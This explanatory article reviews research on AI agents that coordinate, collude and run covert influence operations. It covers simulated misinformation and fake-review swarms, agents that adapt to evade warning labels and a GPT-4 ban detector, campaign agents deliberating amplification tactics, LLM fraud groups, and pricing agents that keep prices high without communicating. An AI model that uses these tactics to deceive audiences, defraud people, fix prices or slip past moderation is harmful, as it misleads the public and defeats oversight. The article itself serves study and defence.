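# Collusion and coordination among AI agents and their influence on people

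## What coordination, collusion and covert influence mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and accounts that carries out many steps towards a goal without a new prompt for each. Agents can post on social networks, review products and set prices, and several agents may act together. The resulting behaviour may be called coordination, collusion, an influence operation or coordinated inauthentic behaviour, terms that overlap and are used loosely. Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, noted that the field lacked a common terminology, and Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, still found no universal definition of collusion.

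### From scripted bots to agents

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of software that make it an agent. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to outside services.

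An agent gets access to a social media account through the scaffold. The operator (the person or organisation that sets up the agent) can supply a password or an access key, or let the agent use a web browser. The agent's memory is usually a set of files where it keeps notes, which the software later feeds back to the model. These notes can keep a persona (an invented name, face and biography) consistent for months. The goal is written in ordinary text, such as an instruction to build support for a new bus lane among local residents. An operator can also start many copies of one agent. Reid and colleagues call each running copy an instance and treat it as a distinct agent, because each works from its own context.

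The older tool is the scripted botnet, a set of automated accounts that follow fixed rules, such as posting a given text at nine o'clock or reposting whatever a certain account posts. These accounts cannot answer replies that the programmer did not foresee, and their repetition exposes them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) lists uniform posting rhythms, duplicated content and shared metadata among the traces that platforms can look for. Agents, by contrast, read a thread before they write in it. A hundred agents with the bus-lane instruction can write a hundred different comments, one as a parent, another as a shopkeeper. When a neighbour objects, they can answer the objection and recall it the following week.

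Automated accounts can use AI to write varied text without being agents. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a for-hire network in Israel whose automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post. Meta considered these accounts the less sophisticated part of the network, used to inflate engagement with its main accounts. Schroeder and colleagues similarly reserve the word "swarm" for several agents that maintain lasting identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue an influence objective with some autonomy. This definition excludes a set of fake accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule, however large the set is, and a large volume of AI-written political posts.

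### The four terms

**Coordination** means that agents' actions depend on one another in a way that serves a common goal, whether or not the agents exchange messages. Hammond and colleagues recount how two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. The bots were not coordinating, because their actions served no common goal. Two charities' agents that raise money for the same famine without knowing of each other do share a goal, but they are not coordinating either, because their actions don't depend on one another.

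It is easy to mistake resemblance for dependence. Let X and Y stand for what two agents do. The two are statistically linked when P(X, Y) differs from P(X)P(Y), i.e. when knowledge of one agent's action helps to predict the other's. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a link is necessary for agents to work together but not sufficient, since a common cause can also produce it. Suppose that a common cause Z, such as the same model reading the same news story, accounts for the whole link. Then the link disappears among cases with the same Z:

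P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z)

Central planning complicates this test, because orders from a single operator are also a common cause. In that case the dependence is in the operator's plan, which has account B post a message in order to echo account A. We can cover both situations by asking whether an agent's behaviour or instructions would have been different if the other agents had been absent or had acted differently.

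**Collusion** is coordination that benefits its members at the expense of outsiders who are entitled to expect independent conduct. That entitlement is the most important part of the definition. A football team coordinates at its opponents' expense, but nobody objects because no one expects team-mates to play independently. A shopper who reads forty reviews, however, expects them to come from forty separate buyers.

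Published definitions of collusion differ on whether it must be secret and whether the agents must act for different parties. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, define collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended and benefits the colluders while harming others. Requiring secrecy works poorly for markets, because sellers can keep prices high by watching one another's public price lists. Reid and colleagues reserve "algorithmic collusion" for agents that act for different people or organisations, while Ren and colleagues include agents under a single controller. The wider usage suits social platforms better, because forty fake reviews mislead a shopper equally whether one operator or ten wrote them.

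Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate about it. It is tacit when they sustain it by observing and responding to one another's behaviour, with no agreement or message. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like human communication. They add that it can be hard to ascribe any intent to a basic trading algorithm, so "goal" here means only what an agent's instructions or training direct it towards, without implying an inner wish to conspire.

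An **influence operation** is an organised attempt to change what an audience believes or does, usually with its source hidden. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) uses the term broadly enough to include advertisers and political campaigns that act openly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a narrower category, the covert influence operation, which it defines as a deceptive attempt to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. One person with one account can run either kind, so the term does not imply coordination among agents.

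Yadav and colleagues propose judging influence operations by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and what they call on people to do. An operation is acceptable only if it passes all three tests, so true statements from a disguised source fail, as do false statements made under the sponsor's own name.

**Coordinated inauthentic behaviour** is Meta's term, and it is more an enforcement rule than a social science concept. Meta's policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, first describes a wider category of complex deception by a network of accounts, Pages or Groups controlled by the same person or people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers "particularly sophisticated forms" of this deception, in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The rule does not depend on content,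 so accurate posts can break it if they come from invented people, and a real person who posts a falsehood under her own name does not break this particular rule.

Meta's definition has changed. An early version required only that several accounts or Pages work together, with fake accounts at the centre. A later version added the condition that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version omits that condition, so a network with purely commercial aims can now qualify. Meta's cumulative counts of the networks it has disrupted therefore span more than one definition, which can affect comparisons between years.

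### Hard cases

Four conditions distinguish the terms: a common goal, mutual dependence, harm to outsiders, and concealment. The table applies these conditions to five cases where people tend to confuse the terms.

| Case | Common goal | Mutual dependence | Harm to outsiders | Concealment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan community posts in unison | Yes | Yes | Usually none | No | Coordination |
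| A company runs an openly labelled fleet of agents | Yes | Yes | None from the coordination itself | No | Coordination, in an open influence operation |
| A thousand copies of one model give the same opinion, unaware of each other | No | No | Possible | No | None of the four |
| One agent runs ten accounts as ten people | Yes | Between accounts, not between agents | Yes, if readers count ten voices | Yes | Potentially coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
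| Agents share a memory file but exchange no messages | Yes | Yes, if they act on the file | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Coordination, and possibly collusion |

The fans are real people using their own names, and anyone who sees a fan hashtag knows what it is. But if they stream a song all night to push it up a chart, they can mislead the chart's readers, who take it to measure separate listeners' choices. Genuine accounts can also coordinate to cause harm. In September 2021 Facebook took down large parts of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory, which had fed resistance to pandemic restrictions. According to Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), the company acted under a new policy for groups that coordinate harm without violating its standards on inauthenticity.

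With the company's fleet, the label matters most, because readers who can see that fifty accounts belong to one firm can treat them as one voice. A label does not make false content acceptable, though. Without the labels, the same posts would be what Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) called "astroturf", an agency's posts that look like the work of individuals. Facebook placed that practice among its grey areas and asked for a wider public discussion of where the boundary should lie.

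The thousand copies are the case most likely to mislead an investigator. Reid and colleagues use the term "model monoculture" for agents that share a base model, training heritage or prompt and therefore share blind spots and errors. Such copies can agree almost word for word without depending on one another, since each would have given the same answer if the other 999 had never run. Even without coordination, this can do harm by giving readers a false impression of wide agreement.

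This case changes if the copies know of one another. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent might reason when it faces a near-duplicate of itself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agent may cooperate because it believes its opponent will probably make the same choice it does. Copies could thus arrive at a joint course of action without exchanging any signal. This is a borderline case of coordination because each copy's choice depends on its belief about the others, but not on anything it has observed them do.

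Accounts and agents need separate counts. If one agent runs ten accounts, there is only one decision-maker, so no agents coordinate. Meta's rule can still apply, because it concerns a network of accounts under common control. If ten instances run one account each, there are ten agents that may coordinate. The public posts could be identical in both cases, so someone who has only the posts can establish that the accounts act together, but not how many agents run them.

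Using the shared memory file counts as coordination once the agents act on its contents for a common end. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file system that both read and write. They compare such indirect links to stigmergy, the way insects organise their work through traces left in the environment. Whether any resulting collusion is explicit or tacit depends on what the file contains. A note telling the next reader to praise a certain seller is effectively a message, so collusion based on it would be explicit. If the file only logs past posts and likes, reading it is closer to watching what the other agents did, and the collusion would be tacit.

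### Three separate questions

Reports about groups of AI agents often go from "the accounts acted together" to "the agents organised themselves" to "the public was deceived". Each claim needs its own evidence.

Analysts use agents' behaviour to judge whether they coordinated. They check the order in which the agents acted, what each agent could see, and whether the pattern remains after accounting for common causes, such as a shared model or a breaking news story.

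Did a person direct it? Posts alone seldom settle this. The better evidence lies in instructions, access logs and payment records, or in an operator's own account. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a striking post may reflect an agent's own course of action or a sentence that its owner typed a minute earlier. Direction also comes in degrees. Schroeder and colleagues, who warn against conflating coordination with autonomy, set out a ladder of four levels:

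1. People use a model to write, translate or vary political messages.
2. People direct a set of accounts with distinct synthetic personas.
3. Agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate objectives themselves, redistribute tasks and keep the campaign going.

Coordination and machine autonomy are separate properties. An office of human trolls can be tightly coordinated without any machine autonomy, and a lone agent can be highly autonomous without coordinating with anyone. As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts. Meta reported in August that it had not yet seen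 threat actors use agentic systems extensively at scale.

To show that an operation influenced people, a study has to compare people who saw its material with similar people who did not, and measure what they believe or do afterwards. The amount of material produced doesn't show influence, and reach is only partial evidence of it. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one Instagram account in the Israeli network that Meta removed, but following an account doesn't mean that someone's opinion changed, and the network's own automated accounts produced some of the visible engagement. Even when coordination and human direction are beyond doubt, the comparison may find no effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

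## How agents that share a goal come to act together

Agents with a common goal can coordinate only if something makes one agent's actions depend on another's. A central planner can do this by assigning tasks, and a group can do it by discussing a plan and voting on it. Telling agents who is on their side may also be enough, since they can then watch those accounts and support them. Agents that interact often enough can also settle into conventions that nobody proposed. Researchers have tried all of these in simulations where language models play every part, including the audience.

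### A leader or a group of equals

A central planner repeatedly checks how the campaign is going, chooses the next tasks, sends them to the members and reviews the results. Ren and colleagues compared a group run this way with a leaderless one in OASIS, an open-source simulator in which agents receive posts from a recommendation system and can like, repost, comment or follow. In the centralised group, a leader agent looked for weak spots, such as false stories that had drawn little engagement, and broadcast tasks to the members then active. In the decentralised group, each agent could see which posts in its feed came from fellow members or already had their support, and decided for itself whether to join in.

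The leaderless agents still shared information. The software gave them a running record of how the group's posts were doing, and they could read one another's "reflections", short lessons that each agent wrote after reviewing its own results. The group did less harm when the researchers removed reflections, and also when each agent could read only its own.

By default, each simulation had 900 ordinary and 100 malicious agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. In the misinformation setting, they counted the likes, reposts and comments that false news stories drew from ordinary agents. In the shopping setting, malicious buyers gave dishonest sellers high ratings and honest sellers low ones, and the researchers tracked the dishonest sellers' sales, revenue and profit. The decentralised group did more harm in both settings. Ren and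 colleagues concluded that this was because agents without a leader tried more approaches, while agents under one controller came to behave alike.

The result could also reflect a weak leader, because a model of this size may plan badly for a hundred accounts. The second model the researchers tried, Llama 3.1 8B, was about as small. The experiment therefore shows that a group can do without a leader, but not that a more capable leader would make the group less effective.

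Ren and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 1 to 100 while holding the group's total activity constant. Many less active accounts outperformed a single very active one, although each added agent brought a smaller gain as the group grew. A lone malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, perhaps because its activity led the recommendation system to favour a narrow set of posts. An operator with many agents therefore gains reach without any one account posting conspicuously often.

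The researchers then tried three countermeasures:

- **Advance advice ("pre-bunking").** The ordinary agents' instructions told them to check sources and watch for common misinformation tactics. This helped least.
- **Warning labels ("de-bunking").** Halfway through the run, a warning appeared on everything the malicious agents had written. Misinformation spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. No real platform could label every malicious post without error, so this is an upper limit.
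- **Bans.** Every ten steps, a detector based on GPT-4 read accounts' recent actions and removed those it judged harmful. Bans did better than advice but worse than the idealised labels.

The decentralised agents adapted to both labels and bans. After the labels appeared, they stopped concentrating on the flagged posts, wrote many more new ones and chose their words more carefully. After bans, the remaining agents imitated ordinary conversation. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth, and the share of malicious accounts it caught also fell. Ren and colleagues considered the centralised group less adaptable because its members' behaviour had converged. The software prompted the evasion. After each round of bans, it sent the remaining agents a list of the banned accounts and their recent actions, with instructions to avoid similar behaviour, but left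 them to work out how.

### The University of Southern California simulation

Ren and colleagues compared agents that followed orders with agents that observed one another. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of Southern California and two other universities, added agents that deliberated as a group and agents that did not know of one another. The study simulated a political campaign on a platform modelled on X. The figures below come from the published version, which has ten runs per condition, up from three in the version released in October 2025.

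Each run had ten campaign agents and forty agents acting as ordinary users. Half of the ordinary users were sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half were opposed. Their profiles drew on real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election. All fifty agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta. At each of fifty steps, an agent saw up to a hundred recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of others. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. Its memory held its past interactions, including how its earlier posts had fared.

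The campaign agents' instructions described them as state-sponsored operators who were to promote a candidate and a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. The researchers varied what else these agents had to work with:

1. **Common goal only.** Each agent knew the goal but not who else was pursuing it.
2. **Teammates known.** Each agent also received the names of the other campaign agents.
3. **Collective decisions.** In addition, every five steps the agents entered a private session and read summaries of their posts, the engagement these had received and their dealings with one another. Each agent proposed three recommendations. A separate "orchestrator" agent, which never posted, counted how many agents had made each proposal and sent the five most popular back to the group.

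Orlando and colleagues built a network that links one agent to another if it commented on or re-shared the other's post. **Density** is the share of possible links within the group that exist. **Clustering** measures how often two agents linked to the same third agent are linked to each other. **Reciprocity** is the share of links that run in both directions. The researchers also compared the wording of agents' posts, the tone of their comments to one another, and how much any two agents overlapped in the posts they re-shared. Higher values mean closer or friendlier behaviour on every measure.

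| Measure | Common goal only | Teammates known | Collective decisions | Ordinary agents, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

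The agents in the first column did not know who their teammates were, yet 83% of their re-shares went to other campaign agents, who made up only 9 of the 49 accounts available to each of them. The hashtag probably explains much of this. An agent told to amplify a hashtag will look for posts that carry it, and at first only campaign agents wrote such posts, so they could find one another through their posts without a list of names. The share rose to 96% when they had the names, and was 95% when they made decisions collectively.

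The simulated public responded somewhat more to the better-organised groups. Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. The hashtag appeared in 42%, 47% and 54% of original posts. Comments from ordinary agents stayed at about one for every three campaign posts, and the audience did not become more diverse. Sympathetic agents took up the hashtag sooner than opponents in every condition.

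In their private sessions, the campaign agents kept returning to five tactics:

1. Boost posts that are already doing well.
2. Keep the message unified, with each member taking a different aspect of it.
3. Seek out receptive users, ask them questions and acknowledge their points.
4. Promote one another's posts and pair members with complementary strengths.
5. Use the same key phrases throughout.

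Orlando and colleagues note that these tactics closely resemble those of real influence operations. But the instructions for each session asked the agents to improve message consistency, audience engagement and collaboration. Unified messaging and common phrases are ways to be consistent, courting receptive users is audience engagement, and mutual promotion is collaboration. Only the first tactic goes much beyond the instructions, and it is a natural reading of an order to amplify. The agents contributed the details, such as pairing one member who posted often with another whose style drew replies.

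### Why names did nearly as much as votes

An agent with a list of its teammates' names can tell from its feed which of them have backed a post, not just that the post is popular. If three teammates have backed it, the agent can add its own support and make the post more prominent for the others. The public feed thus partly serves the purpose of a meeting. One agent explained that it wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". Orlando and colleagues call this a lightweight form of social learning, in which agents copy what has worked for their peers. An agent's stated reason is generated text and may not reflect what produced the action, but the network measures also support this explanation.

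With only ten campaign agents, there is a risk that the second and third conditions look alike simply because both are near the ceiling. When nine in ten possible links already exist, deliberation can hardly add more. The researchers therefore also ran each condition once with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners, over 300 steps. Each agent had only a 4% chance of acting at any step, so the networks were far sparser and the ceiling was no longer a problem. If G, T and C are the values of a measure with a common goal, with known teammates and with collective decisions, the part of the total gain that came with the names is

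(T − G) / (C − G)

Density was 0.028, 0.044 and 0.048 in the three conditions, so the names account for 80% of the gain. They account for about 90% of the gain in clustering and 76% in reciprocity. These percentages are rough and come from single runs, but they suggest that the result in the smaller group was not just a ceiling effect.

Deliberation made more difference to what the agents promoted. Overlap in re-shared posts rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when agents knew their teammates' names and to 0.40 when they made decisions collectively, so the names accounted for only a third of the gain. This is probably because an agent with a list of teammates knows whom to support but not which of their many posts to choose, and a ranked plan narrows that choice.

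A more serious problem with the claim that knowledge alone was enough is that the second condition combined knowledge with a command. Orlando and colleagues describe the conditions as differing only in the information available to the agents, but the instructions that supplied the names also ordered the agents to work with the people on the list, and added that "Coordination is not optional". Separating the two effects would take a fourth condition, with the names but no command. The comparison between the second and third conditions is cleaner, since both used the same instructions and only the third added the private sessions. It supports the narrower finding that once agents know their teammates and have orders to cooperate, meetings add little to how tightly they connect.

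Private communication can matter more when a task has stages that the public feed doesn't cover. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated financial fraud in which scammers attract victims with public posts, win their trust in private messages and then ask for money. Ten malicious agents, placed among a hundred ordinary ones, could recognise each other's posts and choose whether to cooperate. Fraud increased significantly when the researchers gave the scammers a private channel for sharing information.

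The same experiment shows how accomplices increase a persuasive agent's effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had similar success rates in private conversations with their targets, at 64% and 60%. But the DeepSeek-R1 group defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents, while the Claude group defrauded 17%. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to the DeepSeek agents' use of public posts and accomplices to make the scams more visible.

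### Conventions that nobody proposed

So far every group has had an operator who supplied a goal, and most have had a way to recognise members. Agents can also fall into step with neither. A convention is an arbitrary pattern that everyone follows because everyone else does, such as driving on the left. Researchers study how conventions form with the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had language models play it in groups of 24:

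1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses one letter from a list of ten, which the software shuffles every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The agents' records of their last five games are updated, and the software draws another pair.

The instructions mentioned only one other player, so an agent had no reason to think it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Even so, every group settled on a single letter. Groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, while those running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

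The groups were biased in which letter they settled on. In a simpler version with only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Testing the agents individually before their first game would therefore have revealed no bias, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how the agents responded to their past games. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next with a probability of 0.85. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next with a probability of only 0.45. This difference gave M an edge by the third game, and the edge grew in later games.

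Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They took a group in full agreement on one letter and added agents scripted to always play the other. The table gives the smallest number of scripted agents that converted the rest. The "strong" letter is M, which groups favoured when they started afresh, and the "weak" letter is Q.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong letter | To overturn the weak letter |
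|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak letter without any outside push. In comparable laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Here it ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and on which convention was being challenged, so no single tipping point holds for language models. The Llama 3 figures rest on only three runs with a shorter memory, against ten for the others.

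Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' behaviour was emergent. Research on such games is probably in the models' training data, and the agents may simply be reproducing it. To check, they showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what the instructions described. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that play would converge.

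In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had recognised a different game. When asked, every model they tested assumed that it faced one opponent. They argued that the rule "repeat whatever matched first" would hinder general agreement in a large group, because different pairs begin with different letters. They also argued that an agent reciting a known solution would not give up a settled convention under pressure from a minority. The reply is persuasive on the biases and the reversals, which one could hardly predict for each model from the training data. It is less persuasive on convergence itself, which anyone who knows the game would expect.

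Whether agents coordinate because they have read about coordination matters less to someone worried about groups of agents than to a social scientist, since the agents coordinate either way. A campaign's agents could settle on common phrases without being told to, and a few scripted accounts could shift the habits of many other agents.

Larger groups do not seem to protect agents against conformity. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes the chance that an agent adopts an opinion as an S-shaped function of how many others hold it, with one parameter for the pull of the majority and another for the language model's own bias. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority held steady or grew slightly with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found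 that size affects the outcome non-linearly and that the effect differs between models, so a test on a small group may not predict what a large one will do.

### What a model audience can show about people

Two facts limit what the campaign simulations can establish: the agents had orders to campaign, and the people they influenced were not people.

The agents were told what goal to pursue, so nothing in these experiments suggests that agents form conspiracies of their own accord. "Emergent" in the title of Orlando and colleagues' paper refers only to how the agents pursued that goal. But their orders were only a paragraph of instructions and a list of names, in place of the fixed rules of a scripted botnet, and no person chose or approved any of the posts. This matches the third level of Schroeder and colleagues' ladder of autonomy, where agents adjust their messages and coordinate across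 accounts with little supervision.

The models seldom objected to such orders. In the fraud simulation, Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but even the most reluctant of the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. Limited capability was more of an obstacle. When Orlando and colleagues tried smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Models have improved a great deal since, so these weak results are little evidence of what current agents could do.

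A deeper problem with the University of Southern California simulation is that the same model wrote the campaign's posts and decided how the public reacted to them. When a sympathetic agent adopts the hashtag, that shows how Llama 3.3 continues a text about such a user who has just seen it, not that a voter would do the same. The setting also favored the campaign. A fifth of all accounts belonged to it, no moderator removed anything, and each user could see up to a hundred posts per step in a community of only fifty. Orlando and colleagues therefore present their results as comparisons between conditions, not as estimates of real-world impact.

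The same caution applies to the countermeasures. Ren and colleagues' warning labels told readers not to like, share or comment on a post. Language models are trained to follow such instructions, but people often ignore these notices, and some resent them. The labels' success is therefore weak evidence that they would work on a human public. The campaigners' response to the labels is better evidence of how real campaign agents would respond, because those agents would also be language models.

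Even claims about the models need more testing than they have had. Two members of the University of Southern California team later co-wrote *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shows how fragile such simulations can be. The researchers had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and changed only the layout of the text describing each agent's character, for example from prose to a table. GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation changed by as much as 76 percentage points, while another model's changed by one point with the same change in layout.

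Ye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a claim should depend on how many such variations it has held up under. They ask for the least testing of a simulation that explores what might happen, more of one that explains why it happens, and the most of one that guides policy. The campaign simulation's main results come from one model, one hashtag and one wording of each set of instructions. These results are enough to establish that agents can organise a campaign from a goal and a list of names. Showing that the names caused the coordination would require further trials with other models and without the order to coordinate. Finding out whether a human public would respond would require experiments on people.

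## When agents with different owners collude

Orlando and colleagues simulated campaign agents that worked for one operator. Agents that act for rival shops or competing influencers have different owners, and each owner would normally want its own agent to do better than the others. Such agents may still favour one another if they deal with each other repeatedly, because an agent that takes advantage of another can lose that agent's help later.

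### When cooperation pays

Economists analyse this situation as a repeated game, in which the same parties choose each round whether to cooperate. An agent earns C per round while both cooperate, N while neither does, and D if it cheats while the other still cooperates, where D > C > N. The agent gives each round a weight δ (delta), between 0 and 1, relative to the round before. This weight is low if the agent is impatient or unlikely to meet the other again.

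Suppose both agents follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means that they cooperate until the other cheats and never again afterwards. Lasting cooperation is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C / (1 − δ). Cheating brings D now and N in every later round, which adds up to D + δN / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In an example with invented numbers, two agents can promote each other's posts. An agent that promotes the other loses 2, perhaps because its followers tire of the promotion, and the other agent gains 5. If both promote, each gains 3 per round, so C = 3. An agent that accepts promotion without returning it gains 5, so D = 5, and if neither promotes, N = 0. The threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 0) = 0.4. An agent with a weight of 0.5 keeps promoting, because lasting cooperation is worth 6 and cheating is worth 5. If the weight is 0.3,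 cooperation is worth about 4.3, so the agent cheats.

This assumes that the other agent notices the cheating immediately. If it takes two rounds to notice, the cheating agent collects 5 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.63. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when each agent can see what the other has done.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Two agents that never promote each other are also in equilibrium, because neither would gain by being the only one to start. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the same is true of prices, where theory can show which outcomes can last but not which one a given set of agents will reach. Finding that out takes experiments, most of which have been about prices.

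### Language models that set prices

Most later work builds on an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, each with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last hundred rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for the next round. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was software.

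The researchers compared the results with two benchmarks. The first was the competitive price of 1.47, which both firms would charge if each chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price. The second was 1.92, the price a monopolist that owned both firms would charge. The cost per unit was 1.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

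The agents' notes contained a possible reason: of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. On average, the agent then set a higher price. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. This is roughly the pattern of punishment that the theory requires, though milder than a grim trigger.

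In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the first version of the instructions on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, and the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, 29% ended above the competitive price.

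Sellers can collude by dividing up a market as well as by fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them, again without communicating.

### What makes collusion easier or harder

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that high prices depend on the agents being alike. Its experiments used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and varied one difference between the sellers at a time. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

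| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

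**Patience** mattered, as the theory predicts, because a short-sighted agent has little reason to give up a quick gain. But Fish and colleagues found almost no change when they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. Their wording was probably too mild, since it only expressed a preference, while Keppo and colleagues gave their agents different time horizons for maximising profit.

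**The number of sellers** also mattered, in two opposing ways. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the threshold for δ is about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.56 with four, if D is the profit from the most profitable single price cut. The threshold is higher with four because a seller that cheats can draw customers from three rivals at once. But more sellers also push the competitive price down, so a group that cooperates has more to gain. This may be why three agents raised prices further than two, although they took longer to do so.

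**Visible price histories** help agents find a common price and notice when one of them cuts it. Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market where two sellers offer identical goods, all customers buy from the cheaper one, and competition should drive the price down almost to cost. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only periodically updated their probabilities of choosing different prices, moved towards the competitive level. The set-ups differ in several ways, so visibility may not explain the whole difference in prices. But the results show that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions can miss what determines the price.

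Noise should make collusion harder if it hides cheating. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and still found high prices, but their agents could see each other's prices, so the noise didn't hide price cuts.

Adding a third seller lowered the average price the most in Garra's tests of countermeasures. The average was 1.73 with the first version of the instructions. It fell to 1.58 when the instructions warned that someone was monitoring the market, and to 1.51 when the software deducted expected damages for overcharging from the agents' profits. With a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level, it fell to 1.33, slightly below the new competitive price of 1.38. But any extra seller adds ordinary competition, so this test doesn't isolate the effect on collusion. Each figure also comes from only seven runs.

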